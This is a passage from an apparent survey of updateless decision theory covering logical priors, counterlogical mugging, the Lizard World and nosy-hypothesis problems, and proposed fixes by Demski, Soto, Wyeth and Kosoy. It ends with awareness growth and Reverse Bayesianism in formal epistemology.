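Accuracy doesn't identify the right prior either. Once the agent knows the digit, the most accurate probability of "odd" is zero, and an agent that used zero would refuse to pay. Demski argues that we need "a normative standard on probability distributions beyond mere accuracy" to say which prior an updateless agent should use. Anyone who thinks the coin in Nesov's story is fair already relies on such a standard, since the coin landed tails.

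### How much logic the prior should know

One way to choose a prior is to take an agent's beliefs at some early date. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski explored this with an agent that runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses the resulting prices to choose a policy. The policy determines how the agent acts on the same inductor's prices after it has run much longer. The agent pays in counterlogical mugging if the early inductor could not yet compute the digit.

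Choosing the date is difficult. A very early inductor may have no sensible price for "if I follow a policy of paying, I will get $10,000 when the digit is odd", and may not even have begun trading that sentence. An inductor that has run long enough to price the offer sensibly may also have computed the digit, and then its prices will favor a policy of refusing. For a remote digit, there may be a period when the inductor can price the offer but has not yet computed the digit. For the first digit of pi, there may be no such period, because an inductor that can sensibly price sentences about predictors and policies has probably already learned that pi begins with 3.

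An earlier date makes the agent willing to pay in more cases, but Demski pointed out that it also means accepting "crazier possibilities". He called the method a dirty trick because it doesn't specify how to choose the date. A reader suggested letting a still earlier inductor choose the date, but then someone has to choose that inductor's date. Demski concluded that an agent can view its problem from many levels of computing power, and that none of these views stands out as the correct one.

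The reader also said that an agent whose prior contains too little information may hand over control to beings that its makers don't think exist, while too much information may make it miss chances to cooperate with other agents that reason as it does.

### Thin logical priors

A better prior might reflect how the world works but leave the digit uncertain. Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, calls such a prior thin and asks whether anyone can define one. He starts by observing that an agent's probabilities affect its choices much as its goals do. Before a calculation, the agent will accept a loss under one result in exchange for a gain under the other. Afterwards it won't, so the earlier agent has a reason to stop its later self from acting on what it learned.

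A thin prior must be computable, and calculating its probabilities more precisely must not bring in new logical facts. It must also contain enough information about the consequences of policies for an agent to choose between them, and the chosen policies must be able to use the results of later calculations. For example, it should favor computing a digit before betting on whether it is odd or even, while still giving both possibilities some weight.

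The prior may contain some logic from the start. An agent whose prior already includes a digit of pi will never pay in a mugging about that digit, but this causes no conflict between its earlier and later selves, because such conflict comes only from facts the agent learns later. Stability therefore doesn't determine how much logic the prior should contain. Two agents with different amounts of built-in arithmetic could both be stable yet respond differently to the same predictor.

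An agent could also use what Benson-Tilsen calls a small prior, a finite set of beliefs that it calculates once and then uses to decide what to compute next. This would probably be stable, but only trivially. We could say only that the agent does whatever seemed best at one moment in its past.

Garrabrant had hoped to get a logically updateless agent from a new way of viewing logical induction, which he presented in *Universal Inductors*. A universal inductor assigns probabilities to infinite strings of bits and makes no explicit reference to logic. One attempt split the agent into two parts. The first part calculated logical facts. The second, without seeing those facts, used a universal inductor to choose a rule for turning any possible set of facts into an action. Because the inductor had not been given the axioms of arithmetic, it seemed that it might stay uncertain about the digits of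 pi.

The attempt failed because a short program can print the digits of pi. A program that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it usually has to be longer, because it must also specify where the change comes. A powerful universal inductor that has been given the first thousand digits therefore assigns little probability to any continuation except the true one, even though it may still be uncertain which axioms describe its world.

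Benson-Tilsen traces this to the inductor's traders. At first, the inductor gives a remote binary digit of pi a probability near 1/2. After enough time, the probability is near 0 or 1 because the traders have calculated the digit themselves, without anyone announcing it. Nobody can then recover from the prices what the inductor would have believed if the calculation had come out differently.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* reports a more successful construction from 2013. It gives weight to theories that may be inconsistent, such as PA with the added axiom that the billionth digit of pi is even, and PA with the added axiom that it is odd. One of these must be inconsistent and can prove anything, so the method uses random proofs, with short ones more likely. To value a program, the agent considers proofs that derive a payoff from assuming it runs that program, and uses the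 probability of each payoff among those proofs. With suitable theories and weights, the agent pays in counterlogical mugging but still computes the digit for a straight bet. However, someone has to choose the theories and weights, and the construction doesn't determine which choice is right.

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) suggests judging a strategy by how much the agent would have earned by following it, as proved by a trusted theory of counterlogicals. The problem would then be to find that theory rather than a prior. Any method may also be limited in what it can achieve, because an agent has to calculate something to compare policies, and it learns some logic from every calculation. *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* points to a 2023 draft report by Martín Soto on the apparent impossibility of complete logical updatelessness.

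Benson-Tilsen says the question may have no purely mathematical answer. If people's judgments about counterfactuals are partly subjective, what makes a thin prior good may be partly subjective too.

### Wei Dai's bargaining problem

The same issue arises when two agents negotiate. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), Wei Dai imagines one agent that cares only about making paperclips and another that cares only about staples. A powerful being calculates the millionth digit of pi. If it is odd, the paperclip maker gets control of a universe that can produce 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If it is even, the staple maker gets control of a universe that can produce 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples.

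The digit turns out to be odd, and the paperclip maker checks the calculation. The staple maker then asks for control of the universe. It points out that before either of them knew the digit, each would have agreed to swap a 1/2 chance of 10^10 of its favorite objects for a 1/2 chance of 10^20.

If the staple maker is right, agents should honor deals they would have made without knowing facts they now know. Dai asks whether this includes deals they would have made if they didn't know the first digit of pi, or that 1 + 1 = 2. These payoffs make the question more pressing, because swapping is worthwhile for the paperclip maker whenever its prior gives "even" a probability above about one in ten billion. It could therefore have to give up everything it has even if its prior gave the true answer a probability close to 1.

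Nesov first replied that the paperclip maker should keep control. Both agents know the digit, so they should bargain using that knowledge, and the staple maker has nothing to offer in the actual world. He then changed his mind more than once. If both agents will refuse to swap after learning the digit, learning it leaves each with a lower expected payoff, whatever the digit is. Nesov found it hard to believe this was right but had no rule that would avoid it.

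Dai gives the practical example of two people who are building an AI together and have to agree on its goals. They could fix a weighted average of their goals now, but the weights may look wrong once they know more about what the AI can do. Or they could leave the AI to work out a bargain later, when one of them may have less to offer. Under the staple maker's principle, they might have to bargain as if they knew less than they do now. If they started from different states of ignorance, they may not agree on which one to return to.

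### Refusing the counterlogical version

One reply is to pay when the predictor tosses a coin but refuse when it uses a digit of pi. An agent can do this by being updateless about observations only and updating on every calculation. It then needs no special logical prior, and it won't make sacrifices for a world where arithmetic is different.

This loses the agent expected money by its own earlier standards. Before it can compute the digit, it values a policy of paying at $4,950, and it knows that its later self will refuse. If it expects the offer, it can sign a binding contract to pay or build a successor that will. But it would have to choose the terms while it still knows little, and Nesov's agent gets no warning.

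The agent also does badly against some predictors weaker than itself. Suppose an open box holds $1,000, and a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. The agent is fast enough to calculate what the predictor did before choosing. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes then brings $1,000 more, so it always takes both. Even a simple predictor can foresee this and will leave the closed box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while an agent that settled on taking only the closed box before doing the calculation would have got $1 million. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski's early inductor chooses to take only the closed box in a problem of this kind, as long as it chooses early enough for the predictor to take that into account.

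It may also be hard to say which events count as coins. One commenter on the 2012 post imagined a fact about the world locked in a safe whose combination anyone could find by solving a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe is ordinary ignorance, but a calculation could remove it. Similarly, a predictor might replace its coin with a program that produces random-looking bits from a fixed starting number. An agent that hasn't run the program can't predict the next bit any better than a coin toss, but the bit follows from the program by logic alone. An agent with this policy would therefore pay if the predictor tossed a coin and refuse if the predictor ran the program.

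## Whether learning can make up for a poor prior

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, because its policy maps observations to actions. Suppose an agent's prior gives rain a probability of only 0.01, and clouds appear before rain and at no other time. The best policy by that prior includes carrying an umbrella when it is cloudy, since the agent can still leave it at home on clear days. If the agent turns out to live where it rains every day, it stays dry even though its prior was badly wrong.

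This works as long as the agent's choices in one possible world don't affect its payoffs in another. The best policy is then to respond as well as possible to each series of observations, which is also what an updateful agent with the same prior would do. Counterfactual mugging breaks this condition, because a policy of paying on tails is rewarded only if the coin lands heads. Demski argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that a broad prior contains many such links between worlds, and that they can stop a UDT agent from learning. Yet agents need a broad prior, such as Solomonoff's, to learn which world they are in.

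### Repeated demands on one coin

Demski's first example is a counterfactual mugging that never ends. The coin has landed tails and the agent has paid the predictor $100. A week later, the predictor asks for another $100 because of the same toss, and it will keep asking every week. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000 for each week in which it predicted that the agent would have paid after tails.

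A UDT agent never stops paying, because the hundredth payment has the same expected value under the prior as the first, $4,950. Demski assumes that later money counts for less, which keeps the totals finite. If each week's money counts for 1% less than the previous week's, paying forever has an expected value of $495,000 under the prior. In the agent's actual world, the same policy costs the equivalent of $10,000 today and never earns anything.

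Demski suspects that many people who would gladly pay the first time would feel foolish by the hundredth week, especially if the predictor used a digit of pi instead of a coin. Some readers did not share this intuition. One said the case seemed no different from a single mugging with a recurring payment. Another would pay forever for the coin but leaned toward never paying for the digit, because a different digit of pi might conflict with other things the reader had observed. Demski conceded the example appeals only to people who already have the intuition.

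If the predictor instead tossed a new coin every week, an agent that always paid would gain an average of $4,950 a week and could learn from its growing savings that paying works. With a single coin that has landed tails, the agent will never see a benefit from paying, so the case for paying depends entirely on the prior.

### Lizard World

In Demski's second example, the agent's prior gives some weight to Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updateful behavior for its own sake. They richly reward any agent whose policy is updateful, including in how it would act on Earth.

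Suppose the prior gives Lizard World and Earth a probability of 1/2 each, and an agent on Earth will face a counterfactual mugging. A policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of 0.5 times the lizards' reward, so a UDT agent refuses if the reward is more than $4,950. If the prior gives Lizard World only 1%, the agent compares 0.99 × $4,950 with 0.01 times the reward, and refuses if the reward is more than $490,050. At one in a million, the reward would have to be more than about $5 billion. Lowering the prior probability of Lizard World only raises the reward needed to make the agent refuse, and a broad prior may include lizards who offer that much.

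Even when the UDT agent knows that it is on Earth, it keeps to the policy that was best when Lizard World was still possible. An updateful agent with the same prior would ignore the lizards once it had seen that it was on Earth. The lizards could reward refusing to pay a mugger, which may seem harmless, but they could just as well reward never wearing a seat belt on Earth. Demski says that a UDT agent with a broad prior will probably obey "random imperatives from imaginary Lizards".

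This matters for the claim that UDT solves problems like counterfactual mugging. The claim assumes that nothing else in the agent's prior affects the choice. Demski thinks this assumption is implausible when the prior is broad.

One commenter asked why this was a special problem for UDT. An ordinary Bayesian might give a high prior probability to a God who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski replied that evidence can lower the probability an updateful agent gives such a hypothesis, and that a prior that favors simplicity may penalize the hypothesis from the start. Someone training the agent can also correct its estimates of how valuable its actions are.

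Evidence and training don't help a UDT agent, because they leave the prior weight of Lizard World unchanged. A prior that favors simple hypotheses may not help much either, because "Lizards reward agents that refuse every mugging in every other world" is a short description that doesn't mention Earth. If the lizards split a limited reward across many worlds, Earth's share might be too small to matter, but they could instead reserve the whole reward for agents that refuse everywhere.

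The commenter has a point about the God in the example. If he never intervenes, no observation made in life can count against his existence, so an updateful agent may be stuck with its prior too. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors trap an updateful agent in a similar way. But an updateful agent can be misled only by hypotheses that fit its observations, while a UDT agent can also be misled by hypotheses that its observations have refuted.

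Another reader thought worlds like Lizard World might cancel out, since for every world that rewards an action, there may be an opposite world that punishes it. A UDT agent is influenced only if one kind outweighs the other. Demski admitted that he had overstated the problem, but he did not expect everything to cancel, and a small imbalance can be enough to change the agent's choice. Suppose Lizard World, which rewards refusing, has a probability of 1%, a world that rewards paying has a probability of 0.9%, and both rewards are $10 million. Together, these two worlds favor refusing by $10,000 in expectation, which is more than the roughly $4,860 expected from paying on Earth.

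The commenter who raised the apple example also doubted that the problem had much to do with learning. The commenter thought that working out what our priors should be is part of philosophy, and that a reasonable prior would give such gods and lizards little weight. Demski agreed that the two problems are close. A better prior would help, but it would have to make the lizards' probability small in proportion to their reward, and the agent would need it before choosing its policy.

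### Two standards for learning

Demski proposes two standards that would rule out this behavior. Let P0 be the agent's original prior, and let Pn be that prior updated on the first n pieces of information the agent receives.

An agent satisfies Eventual Learning if, at each time t, it follows UDT with Pf(t) as its prior, where f(t) grows without limit. The agent chooses its policy using out-of-date beliefs, but it eventually updates on everything it learns. Suppose it receives one piece of information a day and f(t) is t/2, so on day 1,000 it uses its beliefs from day 500. If it learned on day 10 that it was on Earth, it has ignored the lizards since day 20. If a predictor tosses a coin on day 900 and asks for money that day, the agent still treats both heads and tails as possible, and pays. If the predictor keeps asking for money over the same toss, the agent stops paying on day 1,800.

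Learning-UDT has the stricter requirement that, for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are the best ones according to Pn. This includes P0, so the agent must eventually satisfy its original prior and every updated version of it at once. One reader asked why an agent couldn't follow one of these priors for a while and then move on to the next. Demski answered that every decision after the time set for a given Pn has to agree with that prior.

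The standards differ in the repeated mugging. Paying every week is best according to P0, but refusing every week is best according to the prior updated on the result of the toss. An agent that satisfies Eventual Learning pays for a while and then stops. No agent can satisfy Learning-UDT in this case, because it would have to pay and refuse in the same week. Learning-UDT therefore restricts which priors an agent can have. The prior must give endless muggings and lizards too little weight to affect the agent's decisions indefinitely. Eventual Learning allows a prior that includes them, but requires the agent to eventually stop acting on it.

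Eventual Learning leaves open how quickly the agent should update. If f(t) = t, the agent is fully updateful and never pays in a counterfactual mugging. Demski has in mind a slower rate that lets an agent learn to pay if it keeps meeting the predictor with new coins. He uses Eventual Learning mainly to show that UDT can fail to learn in a way that seems bad, and does not claim that rationality requires it.

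It is an open question whether a prior could be rich enough for an agent to learn about all sorts of decision problems and still satisfy Learning-UDT. Such a prior would have to limit the links between worlds. Demski compares this limit to the common assumption in learning theory that the environment contains no traps.

Demski also imagines a critic who objects that this advice tells agents to be delusional, since an agent shouldn't disbelieve in a link between worlds just because it makes learning harder. He concedes that Lizard World or endless muggings could be real. But he suggests that an agent with limited computing power can only believe in finitely many specific links at a time, which might provide the limit without wishful thinking.

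### Puppies, rainbows and nosy hypotheses

The same problem arises when an agent is unsure which prior is correct. Demski imagines people building a superintelligent AI that will follow UDT. They want it to use their own prior, but they have only narrowed this down to two candidates. The AI will be able to work out which is right. If it is updateless about which prior is correct and gives the two equal weight, it may choose a policy that is catastrophic according to the correct one. Its builders would presumably want it to find the right prior and discard the other.

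The commenter cousin_it doubted that this required departing from UDT. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long computation can reveal which is which. A UDT agent will do the computation and open the right envelope if it has enough time, and otherwise will leave both closed.

Demski replied with an example of an agent learning what is valuable. The agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that only puppies matter and that only rainbows matter, and it will find out which is true before it acts. If rainbows matter, filling the world with them is worth 100. If puppies matter, filling the world with them is worth 90, because they are harder to make. Making the wrong one is worth nothing. The best policy is to make whichever one the evidence supports, which has an expected value of (90 + 100) / 2, or 95. Always making rainbows has an expected value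 of 50, and always making puppies has one of 45. cousin_it is right about ordinary hypotheses like these.

The result changes if each hypothesis also assigns value to what happens in the other world. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". On the nosy rainbow hypothesis, rainbows are what matters, and they matter just as much in the world where the evidence points to puppies. A policy of always making rainbows gets 200 (100 for each world) if this hypothesis is true and nothing if the puppy hypothesis is true, so its expected value is 100.

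| Policy | Ordinary hypotheses | Nosy hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Follow the evidence | 95 | 95 |
| Do the opposite of what the evidence suggests | 0 | 95 |

A UDT agent with the nosy hypotheses makes rainbows even after learning that puppies are what matters. Following the evidence is no longer any better than doing the opposite.

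In this example, the agent ignores the evidence only if the rainbow hypothesis is very nosy. If that hypothesis counts rainbows in the other world at a fraction w of their full value, always making rainbows is worth 50 + 50w, which exceeds the 95 from following the evidence only when w is above 0.9. But the threshold depends on how easy each thing is to make. If filling the world with puppies were worth only 10, following the evidence would be worth 55, and the agent would ignore it for any w above 0.1, even if the puppy hypothesis were not nosy at all.

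Cousin_it was not sure that nosy hypotheses make sense. In the envelope case, a nosy hypothesis would place the $100 in the left envelope even in the world where the money is in the right one. Demski said his argument did not require them to make sense, because a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense that is hard to exclude without learning. He also gave a way to make sense of them. A hypothesis might be that rainbows matter in any computation, including those that simulate other worlds. The world where rainbows matter would contain mathematical facts about what the agent does in the world where puppies matter, and the hypothesis could assign value to those facts.

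The same reasoning applies to the AI's two candidate priors. Suppose the best policy under candidate A is worth 90 and the best policy under candidate B is worth 100, each counting only the case where that candidate is the correct prior. The AI does best by finding out which is correct and using it. But if value under B also depends on what the AI does in the case where A is correct, the AI may follow B's policy in both cases, even after establishing that A is correct. Lizard World is an example, since what happens there depends on what the agent would do on Earth.

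A defender of UDT could accept this result. If a nosy hypothesis makes sense, then acting on it after the evidence has gone against it is another form of paying in a counterfactual mugging. Demski acknowledges that someone who thinks nosy hypotheses always make sense might be satisfied with UDT. The disagreement is then over whether the agent should rely on its prior to determine which hypotheses deserve such sacrifices.

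### Whether UDT would endorse its own continuation

Demski imagines a critic who says that a UDT agent departs from what looks best in its own world only when it has a good reason, and that Eventual Learning makes it ignore that reason. The critic adds that an agent that updates will want to redesign itself to stop updating. Demski answers that a reason drawn from the prior is good only if the prior is good. He also questions whether a UDT agent would have no wish to redesign itself.

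An agent design "tiles" if an agent with that design would choose to keep it and pass it on to its successors. Early work studied agents that had to prove that their actions would meet some criterion. Löb's theorem was an obstacle, because it implies that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove, as a general rule, that whatever it proves is true. An agent that reasons in such a system therefore has trouble proving that it can trust a successor that reasons the same way. In 2025, Demski and colleagues sketched tiling results that avoid this obstacle. They studied agents that maximize expected utility, including several versions of UDT.

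A commenter on Demski's post had argued that an evidential version of UDT probably does not tile. Such an agent treats its choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Suppose a person is deciding whether to program an AI to take some action in 1,000 years. The person's decision is probably correlated with those of other humans and evolved species. If the AI instead decides for itself at that time, using a computer the size of Jupiter, its choice is probably correlated with those of other superintelligences. The earlier agent may not want the later one to act on correlations that the earlier agent doesn't share, so it may build something other than a UDT agent.

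Demski replied that every tiling result needs assumptions. This counterexample would fail if an action always had the same correlations as an earlier decision to guarantee that action. The commenter agreed but did not want to rely on such a big assumption in practice. Demski sees such results as "sanity checks", which show that a decision theory behaves reasonably in easy cases.

Even a strong tiling theorem would not show that an agent's prior was good. If P0 gives Lizard World enough weight, obeying the lizards is the best policy by P0, and a UDT agent that checks its design against P0 will find nothing wrong. Demski expects that an agent with a broad prior would probably modify itself anyway, out of ignorance. He adds that if he can see UDT's learning problem, rational agents can too. But an agent that sees the problem will not fix it unless it has some way to doubt its own prior.

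### What every update gives up

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on these questions, thinks no general solution exists. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) describes a choice between the benefits of information and the benefits of commitment. An agent that learns a digit of pi can use it in many situations, but if it lets the digit affect its decisions, it can no longer coordinate with the version of itself that would have found a different digit. The same is true of every other fact it might learn.

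Soto argues that an agent would lose the benefits of commitment if it learned everything first and then decided which facts to use, because that decision would itself depend on everything it had learned. If the decision did not depend on those facts, the agent would be updateless about them.

His main example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who waits to see what the other does can always avoid a crash, but an opponent who knows this will never swerve. A driver who commits to going straight will beat anyone who waits, but two drivers who commit will crash. Because agents can also learn about each other by thinking, an updateless agent may want to commit before it has thought much, when its beliefs are at their worst. Soto quotes Demski, who describes two such agents as being in "a race to make the most uninformed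 decision".

In reply to Demski's post, Soto wrote that an agent either updates and exposes itself to harmful information, or refuses to update and stays stuck with its prior. Demski thought that an agent could get some of the benefits of both by paying the predictor only a limited number of times, or some fraction of the time. Soto answered that this only mixed the two options, since the agent still had to choose one of them in each decision. Demski saw no conflict between the two positions, and they do seem compatible. Paying twice and then stopping may be a sensible compromise, but neither of them has derived the right number of payments from a neutral starting point.

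Soto therefore recommends studying which kinds of information are usually safe to learn in the actual world. He doubts that one simple rule fits all agents, because each has to judge from its own prior what is worth learning. He also considers which kind of agent would last longer. Gamblers who maximize their expected winnings tend to go broke sooner than cautious ones, and updateless agents might fail in the same way by staking too much on their priors. But updateful agents might lose most of their resources to opponents who exploit them.

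### When consistency conflicts with learning

Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, traces the problem to the Bayesian ideal of consistency. Dutch book arguments and conditioning already require consistent bets and beliefs. UDT also requires the agent's later actions to be consistent with what its earlier self would have wanted. Wyeth accepts consistency as a useful standard but thinks UDT takes it unreasonably far.

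Wyeth argues that a prior is just a set of mistaken beliefs unless it captures something about reality. He finds this tolerable for ordinary Bayesians, because reasonable priors tend to converge in practice, but an updateless agent does not benefit from this convergence.

It is also unclear how early that prior should be. Wyeth spent a week talking to UDT researchers and found no consensus. One view is that the agent should keep the commitments it would have made at the earliest possible time, even before it existed, because other agents may have studied its program when deciding whether to create it. At that earliest time, it would have known nothing about the universe except what it could work out by pure reason.

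A later starting point, such as shortly after the agent's creation, seems safer, but the agent could then make its commitments at that time and would not need UDT. Wyeth answers that no agent can think through every possible commitment at once, so it has to work out later what it would have committed to. Wei Dai's version of UDT extends this approach to the agent's earlier mathematical beliefs. Wyeth objects that a single early mistake about mathematics could then permanently commit the agent to a stupid strategy.

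Wyeth's alternative starts with an EDT agent that can modify itself. Each time it does so, it uses everything it knows, including the mathematics it has learned so far, to choose a policy for its future self. It should do well on any Newcomblike problem it foresees. Writers on LessWrong call the resulting agent "Son of EDT".

This agent could still repeat UDT's mistakes if it modified itself as soon as it was created, when it knew almost nothing. Wyeth hopes that it would have to do a lot of mathematics before concluding that it should modify itself. It might have sensible beliefs by then, but the timing of the first modification would matter as much as the choice of prior does for UDT. Demski faced the same difficulty in choosing how long to run his early inductor. Wyeth acknowledges that the scheme is "highly heuristic and ramshackle" and that repeated modifications could leave the agent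 with an incomprehensible policy. He also leaves open a solution within UDT, in which a carefully built prior makes almost every commitment look bad until the agent is smart enough to make good ones.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

Scott Garrabrant and a researcher known as Diffractor suggested to Demski that an updateless agent might treat its policy as a bargain between hypotheses. A standard UDT agent adds up the payoffs in different worlds, weighted by the prior. If it would pay once by this rule, it would also pay a thousand times. A bargain can instead limit how much the agent gives up in one world for gains in another.

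*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives an example in which the agent starts with $500 and the predictor makes five offers based on the same coin. Each time the agent agrees to pay, it loses $100 if the coin landed tails and gains $10,000 if it landed heads. Demski uses John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. He assumes that each side would have nothing without an agreement.

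| Times the agent pays | Final wealth after heads | Final wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The product is highest when the agent pays twice. A standard UDT agent would pay all five times. With more money the bargaining agent would pay more often, but always stop after giving up about half its wealth. For example, if it had $5,000 and received 50 offers, it would pay 25 times.

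Demski notes that a policy reached by bargaining can be described as the best policy under some fixed prior, but the bargain determines the weights in that prior, which need not be 50-50 even for a fair coin. In this example, an agent that maximized expected money would be willing to stop after two payments only if its probability of heads were exactly 1/101. The bargain therefore gives heads a weight of about 1%.

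The result depends on both sides starting from nothing. If the agent keeps its $500 when there is no agreement, the tails side loses $100 with every payment and gets nothing back, so it will never agree to pay. Demski recognizes that the paying side has no reason to bargain in a single mugging, but he imagines that it might agree as part of a larger deal in which each hypothesis sometimes benefits. He also hopes that a fair bargain would give little to Lizard World, because it is "too greedy", but he has not worked out how. A full theory would have to specify which hypotheses take part and what each gets if bargaining fails, and these choices could affect the agent's policy as much as a prior does.

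### Physics, logic and observation

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who studies learning agents, agreed in a comment on Demski's post that no agent can both learn and remain perfectly faithful to its prior. She compared the problem to traps. An agent can avoid traps only by relying on its prior, and it misses some opportunities as a result.

Her own position is that an agent should rely on a prior about physics but learn about logic. The two cases do seem different, because an agent may get only one chance to find out whether a cliff is dangerous, but it can make many guesses about digits of pi, check them and improve its method before anything important depends on the answer. Kosoy's formal criterion for such agents requires them to have no regret, which means roughly that in the long run they do about as well as if they had known the right policy from the start. She believes that this criterion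 implies something like Eventual Learning but has not yet proved it.

In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy describes an approach in which her prior about physics can be a set of probability distributions, much like the imprecise credences discussed earlier. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value under the worst distribution in the set for that policy. Suppose the set gives heads a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 in a counterfactual mugging. Paying then has an expected value of at least $910, so the agent pays. If the range starts at 0.005 instead, paying could have an expected value of −$49.50, so the agent refuses. The decision therefore depends on the set, which someone still has to choose.

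A simpler compromise is to update on computations but not on observations. An agent with this policy pays when the predictor tosses a coin but refuses when it uses a digit of pi. Supporters argue that such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, which should prevent the worst races to commit early. Soto doubts that this is enough, because agents may not agree on which facts are computations. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that there is no sharp boundary between truths of logic and truths about the world. Soto adds that even if agents do agree, some may see an advantage in committing themselves before they have done the computations, and the others would then have to deal with those agents.

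The compromise resolves Wyeth's complaint about agents that stay wrong about mathematics forever, because the agent corrects such mistakes as soon as it finds them. It helps much less with Lizard World, because the agent learns by observation that it is on Earth, and so will still obey the lizards if its prior gives them enough weight. It will also keep paying $100 a week for a coin that landed tails years ago, although it would refuse the same demand about a digit of pi once it had computed the digit.

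## Changing the prior itself after new ideas or reflection

An agent that conditions on evidence still relies on its original prior, and Demski's Eventual Learning changes only the timing of the conditioning. An agent can also replace its prior if it decides that it should have started from different probabilities, and then reason from those instead. It can do this after having a new idea or after thinking more about how to choose a prior.

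### Possibilities nobody had considered

Philosophers use "awareness growth" to mean coming to consider a possibility for the first time. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give the example of someone wondering which film the local cinema will show tonight. She has considered that it could be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy. If she then realizes that it could be a drama, she expands her options by adding a new one. If she realizes that the dialogue could be easy or hard to follow, she refines her options by splitting each in two.

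Conditioning can't describe either change. She has not learned that any statement she had considered is true, so she has nothing to condition on. And if her credences were 0.6 for a thriller and 0.4 for a comedy, she had no credence left for a drama, and conditioning can't raise a credence of zero.

In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases called Reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between the old probabilities. Suppose she now gives "drama" a credence of 0.2. Thrillers and comedies share the other 0.8 in their old ratio of 3 to 2, so they get 0.48 and 0.32. If she later learns that the film is not a drama, conditioning takes her back to 0.6 and 0.4. The rule doesn't determine how much credence "drama" should get, so 0.01 or 0.9 would satisfy it equally well.

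Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argued that no plausible restriction of the general rule of Reverse Bayesianism gives the right results. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, retells her main case. A guest in a flat hears someone singing in the shower. She gives a probability of 1/2 to the landlord and 1/2 to her friend Bob, who is a tenant, so "a tenant is singing" also gets 1/2. Then she realizes there may be another tenant. Reverse Bayesianism keeps the landlord as likely as Bob and as likely as "a tenant", so Bob and "a tenant" must stay equally likely, which leaves a probability of zero for the other tenant.

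Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, repairs the rule by adding an earlier stage. Before the guest compares old and new probabilities, she has to decide which of her new statements correspond to which old ones. She might decide, for example, that her old statement "a tenant is singing" had always meant only that Bob was singing. The ratios would then cause no problem. But the repaired rule gives an answer only after she has matched the statements. In Roussos's model she makes that choice herself, with the advice to disturb her earlier reasoning as little as possible.

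Steele and Stefánsson's more basic objection is that a new idea can be relevant to the old options. In one of their cases, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house after she said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair and are not just friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning his surprise birthday party. An affair now seems less likely relative to friendship, so the ratio between the probabilities of two old options has changed.

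Refinement can have the same effect. Suppose the filmgoer thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and associates easy language with thrillers. When it occurs to her that films differ in how difficult their language is, she expects easy language and becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. A defender of the rule could say that she first became aware of the distinction, with all ratios intact, and then learned something from it. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step unmotivated, since nothing happened that she could have learned from. She might have learned by thinking, as Einstein did when he derived the drift in Mercury's orbit. But then the rule applies only until she has thought about what the new idea implies, which makes it much less useful.

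They conclude that the ratios should stay fixed only when the new idea is irrelevant to comparing the old options. Its relevance depends on the case, so there is no general method for identifying which credences should stay the same.

### What the usual arguments require

Pettigrew examined what six arguments for conditioning imply about awareness growth. All six support conditioning on new evidence, but they have conflicting implications for how to respond to new ideas.

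Two of the arguments for conditioning show that it is the plan for responding to evidence with the highest expected value according to the prior. A reasoner can't calculate the expected value of a plan for responding to new ideas, because she can't consider a particular idea before she has had it and so has no credences about which ones will occur to her. These arguments therefore allow any response to a new idea.

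Another two arguments show that a reasoner's current credences must be an average of the ones she might move to. Otherwise she is open to a sure loss, or is less accurate, however things turn out, than she could have been. This requirement is weak, because almost any change meets it if she would have made an opposite change in a situation that never arose. Suppose she gives probability 1/2 to her friend Jan being on the political left and 1/2 to Jan being on the right. She might respond to the distinction between socialists and communists by raising "right" to 7/12, as long as she would have responded to some distinction on the right by raising "left" to 7/12.

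The last two arguments, one of them Dmitri Gallow's, are stricter. They require her to adopt the credences that her prior expects to do best. If she gives 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative, and then learns that there are two kinds of liberal, her credence in "liberal" must stay at 1/3. Pettigrew thinks this is too strict. She might reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four positions, because she would have done so had she known of them from the start. Her credence in "liberal" would then rise to 1/2. His example relies on the principle of indifference, but his objection requires only that her choice be permissible.

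If she realizes instead that Jan might be a leftist, a fourth option she had overlooked, even these arguments don't determine her new credences, because her old ones don't cover all the possibilities. Keeping the old credences at 1/3 each would be a mistake, because she would then pay £1 for each of three bets that return £3 if Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, respectively. She would lose £3 if Jan is a leftist and break even otherwise. She therefore has to lower at least one of the three credences, but the argument doesn't determine which or by how much.

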